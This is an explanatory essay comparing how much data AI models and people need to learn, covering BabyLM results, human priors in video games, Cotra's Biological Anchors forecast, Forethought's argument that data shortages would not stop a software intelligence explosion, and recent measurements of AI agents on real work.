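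Replay takes extra compute but no new experience. Replaying one old token for every ten new ones adds about 10% to the training compute, and replaying one for every new token doubles it. A developer might use replay instead of other users' data to balance one person's corrections. However, these experiments cover fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, and an assistant that learned this way would have to stay stable through thousands of small updates over several years.

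The developer can also avoid weight updates by using external memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that an agent can still lose access to an old note when newer ones rank above it in search results. But mistakes are easier to correct in external memory, because the developer can delete a bad note, while a bad lesson spread across millions of weights is much harder to remove.

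## How far behind human learners is AI, and does that slow progress?

A leading language model trains on at least 50,000 times as many words as a person takes in while growing up. This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because a person brings a great deal of knowledge to every new task and a network trained from scratch has none. But even pretrained models seem to need far more practice than people to master a new skill. Forecasters disagree about whether this will slow AI progress, partly because AI might itself find a better learning algorithm.

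The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the comparison in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, this makes 210 million words in 18 years, which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. (A word is usually slightly more than one token, which lowers both ratios by about a quarter.)

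Patel finds a smaller gap in driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Patel estimates that self-driving cars needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even if all 16 earlier years of the teenager's life count as practice. The ratio varies by company. According to a 2026 LessWrong essay on the gap, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 3,600 times the teenager's 93,000 waking hours over those 16 years. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles on their own, which is about 70 times the teenager's waking hours at the same speed, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

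The word count also doesn't measure breadth of knowledge. A frontier model can answer questions about medicine, law and chemistry in dozens of languages, and no person learns all that from 200 million words.

### What a model can learn from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests how well language models can learn from about as much text as a child gets. Its main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the winners of the first round beat Llama 2 on the contest's tests, although Llama 2 was trained on trillions of tokens.

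*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest results. Models could train on their text up to ten times. The rules don't limit compute, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the language tasks.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
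| GPT-2 design with ordinary training | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Best new entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. With 10 million words it scored higher than the GPT-2 design did with 100 million, so on these tests better training more than made up for having a tenth of the text. But none of the new entries in the main track beat GPT-BERT.

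On a grammar test where a model has to prefer the correct sentence in each pair, some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They did worse than people on broader tests of language understanding, and they couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that the circuits needed for this kind of learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

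Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that a model can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. For example, the model may go through all its text ten times, which children don't do. Grammar therefore accounts for very little of the gap in data use between models and humans. Training on trillions of tokens mostly gives models knowledge and the ability to adapt to new tasks.

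### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a game in which players have to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster, and didn't tell players the goal. They then redrew the game to hide familiar cues without changing the rules or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

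| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects with misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone went for the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did when both were plain blocks. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random and many gave up, so the 20-minute average may understate how difficult it was.

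An RL agent that sought out novelty learned a simpler game of the same kind. Hiding most of the cues did not significantly change how long it took to learn. It took nearly twice as long only when similar objects no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network processes similar-looking patches of an image in similar ways.

In an early test on a small game, the agent needed about 4 million key presses with or without the cues. People needed 3,000 with the cues and 6,500 without them, so hiding the cues reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. At the same pace, a person playing the hardest version of the larger game for 20 minutes would make about 60,000 key presses. That is still far fewer than 4 million, and the larger game was too large for the agent to learn at all.

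The visual cues explain roughly a tenfold difference in speed. The players still knew that things fall, that the arrow keys move the character and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and they struggled to finish it themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, human players saw a princess, assumed that reaching her was the goal and walked straight to her. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

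### Evolution, eyesight and brain size

People may get some of this knowledge from evolution, which would make it unfair to compare them with an untrained network. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but 3 billion genetic letters at two bits each take only 0.75 gigabytes. By comparison, a trillion 16-bit weights take 2,000 gigabytes.

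A genome can still hold a good learning algorithm and a set of goals. Curiosity, for example, may take very little space to describe. The LessWrong essay cites Agent57, an RL agent that rewards itself for finding new situations. It beat a standard human score on all 57 Atari games, including some where ordinary agents almost never find a reward. Patel also thinks that evolution mostly found good settings and goals for learning. But he adds that this can't explain why AI needs so much data for each additional skill after pretraining, when an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

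Children also see, hear and touch the world, which a word count leaves out. The LessWrong essay estimates how much information reaches a child's brain from the eyes by the age of 12:

1. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, which carry about 10 bits per second each.
2. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so together they supply 1.2 times as much information as one.
3. Over 200 million waking seconds, this adds up to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

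At about 4 bits of information per token, the essay's estimate of what a person senses by adulthood equals 600 trillion tokens, 15 times as much as a text dataset of 40 trillion tokens. Patel's estimate is the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands because there is no agreed way to convert what a person sees into tokens.

People born blind provide better evidence than either estimate. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, wrote in reply to the essay that over 99% of sensory data is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. So sight can't be the main reason people learn so efficiently in general, though it may save a new driver a lot of practice.

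Adding pictures has not helped small language models much. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry in the BabyLM contest's image track beat the organisers' own models. In 2025, the best of those models scored 55.8 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best text-only model. The organisers supplied images already processed by another network, which may have limited the results of entrants who used them.

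Brain size seems to explain little of the 50,000-fold gap in data. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and Patel puts the largest language models at about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is worth one parameter, the brain is 20 to 30 times larger. But by the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model would need only about seven times less data.

Size could matter more for self-driving cars. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion four-bit parameters, which is nearly 5,000 times fewer than the brain's synapses. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model five times smaller than the compute-optimal one needs about 70 times as much data to reach the same loss, and a model more than seven times smaller can't reach it with any amount of data. If driving follows a similar law, Tesla may be using billions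 of miles of driving data to make up for its cars' small computers.

### Learning from context and from imagination

The LessWrong essay argues that the fair comparison is between a person and a pretrained model that learns from its context. AI now does very well on that comparison. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a player works out the rules of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model used actions more efficiently than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of the levels.

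The result depends partly on the software around the model. The foundation later tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software. Still, these games test the same skill as the 2018 experiment, in which people were hundreds of times more efficient than an RL agent.

There are similar signs outside games. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with no public programming instructions into a game console. The model worked out the controls from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games on the first try. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi quotes Anthropic's report that the model got better at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. With a simulated two-armed robot, it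 beat most AI systems built specifically for robots.

Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds, then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. He doesn't rely on comparing a teenager's driving lessons with all of Waymo's data. If such an algorithm existed, he says, companies would have used it, because that would be much easier than what they did. The essay replies that such a model might be too large for a car's computer. Nobody has run the experiment, and success in short games doesn't show that a model can build up a complicated skill over months.

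People may also practise in their heads. Similarly, EfficientZero V2, an RL agent, learns a model of each game and plans with it. After two hours of play, its average score on Atari is 2.4 times the human reference, but this average depends heavily on a few games. The agent beats the human score on 15 of 26 games and scores very poorly on some that need long exploration. In Private Eye, it scores 100, while people score about 70,000.

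Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts when comparing learning algorithms. If AlphaZero had simulated most of its 40 million games internally, he would still want them counted. People also have limited time for imagined practice, since someone replaying an earlier conversation isn't paying attention to the current one.

The numbers support him on language. For replay alone to explain a 50,000-fold gap, a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour would have to replay 100 million words for each hour awake, or about 28,000 a second. Replay could still explain a smaller gap, such as a tenfold one.

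The gap between human and AI learners has more than one explanation. People pick up new games quickly largely because of what they already know, and pretrained models now have a lot of this kind of knowledge too. The more persistent difference is how much expert practice a model needs to become dependable at a whole job.

### From sample needs to a date

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy used sample needs to forecast when AI would transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra's report is known as *Biological Anchors* because it starts from estimates of how much computation brains and evolution have done. Its main method comes down to

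training compute = compute per second of thinking × horizon × number of samples.

The horizon is how long the model must act before the developer can tell whether it did well. It might be under a second for predicting a word and months for running a business. The number of samples grows with the size of the model.

Suppose the model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of thinking, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, and needs 10¹⁵ samples.

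| Horizon | Training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 10³¹ |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 10³⁴ |
| 1 million seconds (12 days) | 10³⁷ |

Cotra gave weight to short, medium and long horizons, and to two biological estimates of the computation needed. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second does 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or 32 years, while repeating all of evolution would take about 10⁴¹. The estimate therefore differs by a factor of 10¹⁷ depending on whether a lifetime or evolution is the fair comparison. After adding assumptions about hardware prices, spending and better algorithms, Cotra gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050, then moved the date to about 2040 in 2022.

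The lifetime figure alone was too optimistic. Training Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a human brain uses in a lifetime by this estimate, yet the model is nowhere near as capable as an adult. A developer with as much compute as a human brain still needs an algorithm that uses it as well as the brain does.

The longer horizons now look too pessimistic, at least for software. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Even Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used 20,000 times less compute than the figure in the table's one-second row. Models learned most of what they know from predicting the next token, and much of that knowledge proved useful for long tasks. Cotra had already given more weight to short horizons in her 2022 revision.

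Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, an improvement of 1.3 to 1.4× a year. Genewein and colleagues cite measurements of 3× to 6× a year. But Cotra was forecasting a transformation of the whole economy, and success with software doesn't refute the long horizons for work where feedback takes months, such as drug development.

### Common work and unfamiliar work

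Patel expects sample inefficiency to matter little for common office tasks. Developers can pay for huge amounts of practice on spreadsheets or contracts because they can spread the cost over billions of uses. He cites AI companies' revenue growth as evidence that this already works.

OpenAI's results fit this view. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company trained the model to make slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of law, finance and other fields. The model completed more than twice as many assignments in one legal set as Claude Fable 5.2 did, at about a sixth of the cost.

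Work that keeps presenting new problems is different, and Patel includes software engineering in this group. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI will make their work more valuable.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a simple model of why people would still be needed. A task consists of E decisions. The agent can't guess what its user wants in a share ν of them, and the user also spends effort c per decision on checking and corrections:

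human effort = (ν + c) × E.

If ν is 10% and c is 0.05, a task with 1,000 decisions takes 150 units of human effort, and one with 10,000 takes 1,500. A better agent reduces both ν and c, but a task ten times as long still takes ten times the effort.

Liang acknowledges that this follows directly from the assumptions. The most important one is that the agent doesn't learn during the task. If its chance of needing help instead fell with experience, to 1/t at decision t, it would ask about 7 questions in 1,000 decisions and only 10 in 10,000. Learning during the task would change the result far more than a better starting point would. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that agents already do some learning of this kind, at least while the lessons fit in their context.

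### Would a data shortage stop AI from speeding up AI research?

In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what would happen if AI took over AI research. Better AI would find better algorithms, which would produce still better AI, without needing many more chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion and concludes that data shortages would slow the process but not stop it from accelerating.

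One cause of delay is what Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, from millions of human-written explanations and programs. If AI systems invent a better design, only a few documents will describe it at first. A human expert could learn it from those, but an AI that needs thousands of examples could not. An AI that was as good as human researchers at the old methods may therefore be worse than them at working with the new design. It could write the missing examples itself, but that takes time and compute.

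Another delay comes when AI surpasses the best human experts, who then have nothing better to demonstrate. Developers now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their work, or by having AI rebuild software that people have already written. Beyond expert level, AI would have to produce better examples itself, by thinking longer or by setting problems with answers it can check. RL already does this in some areas, but Forethought expects it to be harder than collecting the knowledge people already have.

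Forethought would be surprised if these delays more than doubled the length of the explosion. It argues that they lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. For example, if three successive improvements that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still doubles in speed each time.

That conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it doubled at each stage, from 1.5 times to 3 and then 6, every improvement would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. A constant or shrinking paradigm tax is plausible, because AI that has learned to master one new design from few examples can probably do so again. It is less clear that the handicap from the human-quality ceiling would stay constant or shrink. Computers can still check proofs easily, but checking whether a research plan was wise may take longer as the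 plans get more ambitious.

Forethought also accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the start. There is plenty of code to train on, but very little data showing how a good researcher chooses what to work on. If skills learned through RL don't transfer well between tasks, developers may have to create training tasks for nearly every part of AI research.

### Can AI find a better learning algorithm?

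After the explosion, Forethought expects AI to learn most other jobs quickly. If a thousand people in a profession recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI could learn most of the work within a year. This depends on AI having found an algorithm that learns from messy data about as efficiently as people do. With today's algorithms, 300 years of recordings may be far too little.

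Humans prove that such an algorithm is possible. Forethought also points out that learning algorithms carry over to new fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Developers invented the transformer for language and now also use it for images, sound and robots. An algorithm that AI discovers in a data center could therefore work in a hospital.

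The brain doesn't show how hard the algorithm is to find, though. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it, and its solution may depend on the brain's particular hardware. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved. Much of the improvement that researchers attribute to better algorithms may come from better data.

Patel similarly argues that open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months because rivals can copy a model's data by collecting its answers, but can't copy the details of how its developer trained it. This is weak evidence, because the answers would also pass on abilities that came from better algorithms, so rivals could catch up quickly in either case.

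Small experiments are more encouraging. In the BabyLM results, GPT-BERT needed less than a tenth as much text as an older design, and participants in the Slowrun contest cut the text needed by a factor of nearly 13 by using much more compute. Closing a gap of a factor of thousands would take several more advances of that size, assuming their effects multiplied.

Such experiments are also fast enough for AI to run in huge numbers. The BabyLM version of GPT-BERT has 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeated passes. By the 6 × N × D rule, training it took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 20 minutes on a chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second. With 10,000 such chips, AI researchers could try a million variations in about a day and a half. They would need better tests, or they would find algorithms that are good at BabyLM and little else.

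Compute could still be the obstacle if a human-like algorithm works only in very large networks. The LessWrong essay predicts that most further savings in samples will require more compute per sample, as imagined practice does. In that case, AI might find the algorithm but need years of new chips to use it widely. Byrnes instead expects a single gaming graphics card to be enough to train human-level AI from scratch. No experiment has tested either prediction at the relevant scale.

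AI could also get around the problem without a new training algorithm. Forethought suggests that models could learn a job within their context, storing their own internal representations as well as text. This seems the most promising route, since ARC-AGI-3 already shows efficient learning of this kind. But people build on years of experience in a job, and no current result shows a model doing that from context alone.

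### How well AI does real jobs

AI agents are improving rapidly at real work but still trail human professionals. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents match or beat a professional's work on projects that freelancers were paid to do. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

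A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that sample inefficiency is holding back AI in general. The rise doesn't show that models now learn more efficiently, because developers also gave them far more data and compute. Patel's account allows for such fast progress on any work that developers can turn into training tasks.

Epoch AI got a less favourable result in the same month when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that did so much better on legal assignments, averaged 65% on this less standardised work. That was 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

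A few tasks from one organisation can't represent office work as a whole, and an employee at Epoch AI has had months to learn what colleagues expect. But that advantage is part of what the test measures, because a new employee also starts without that knowledge and has to learn it. A fairer test of sample efficiency would give the models the same months of feedback and record how quickly they improved.

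The kinds of mistakes the models made on research tasks also matter for Forethought's forecast. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. An AI that has to find a new learning algorithm needs to avoid these mistakes, and developers have little data for teaching it how.
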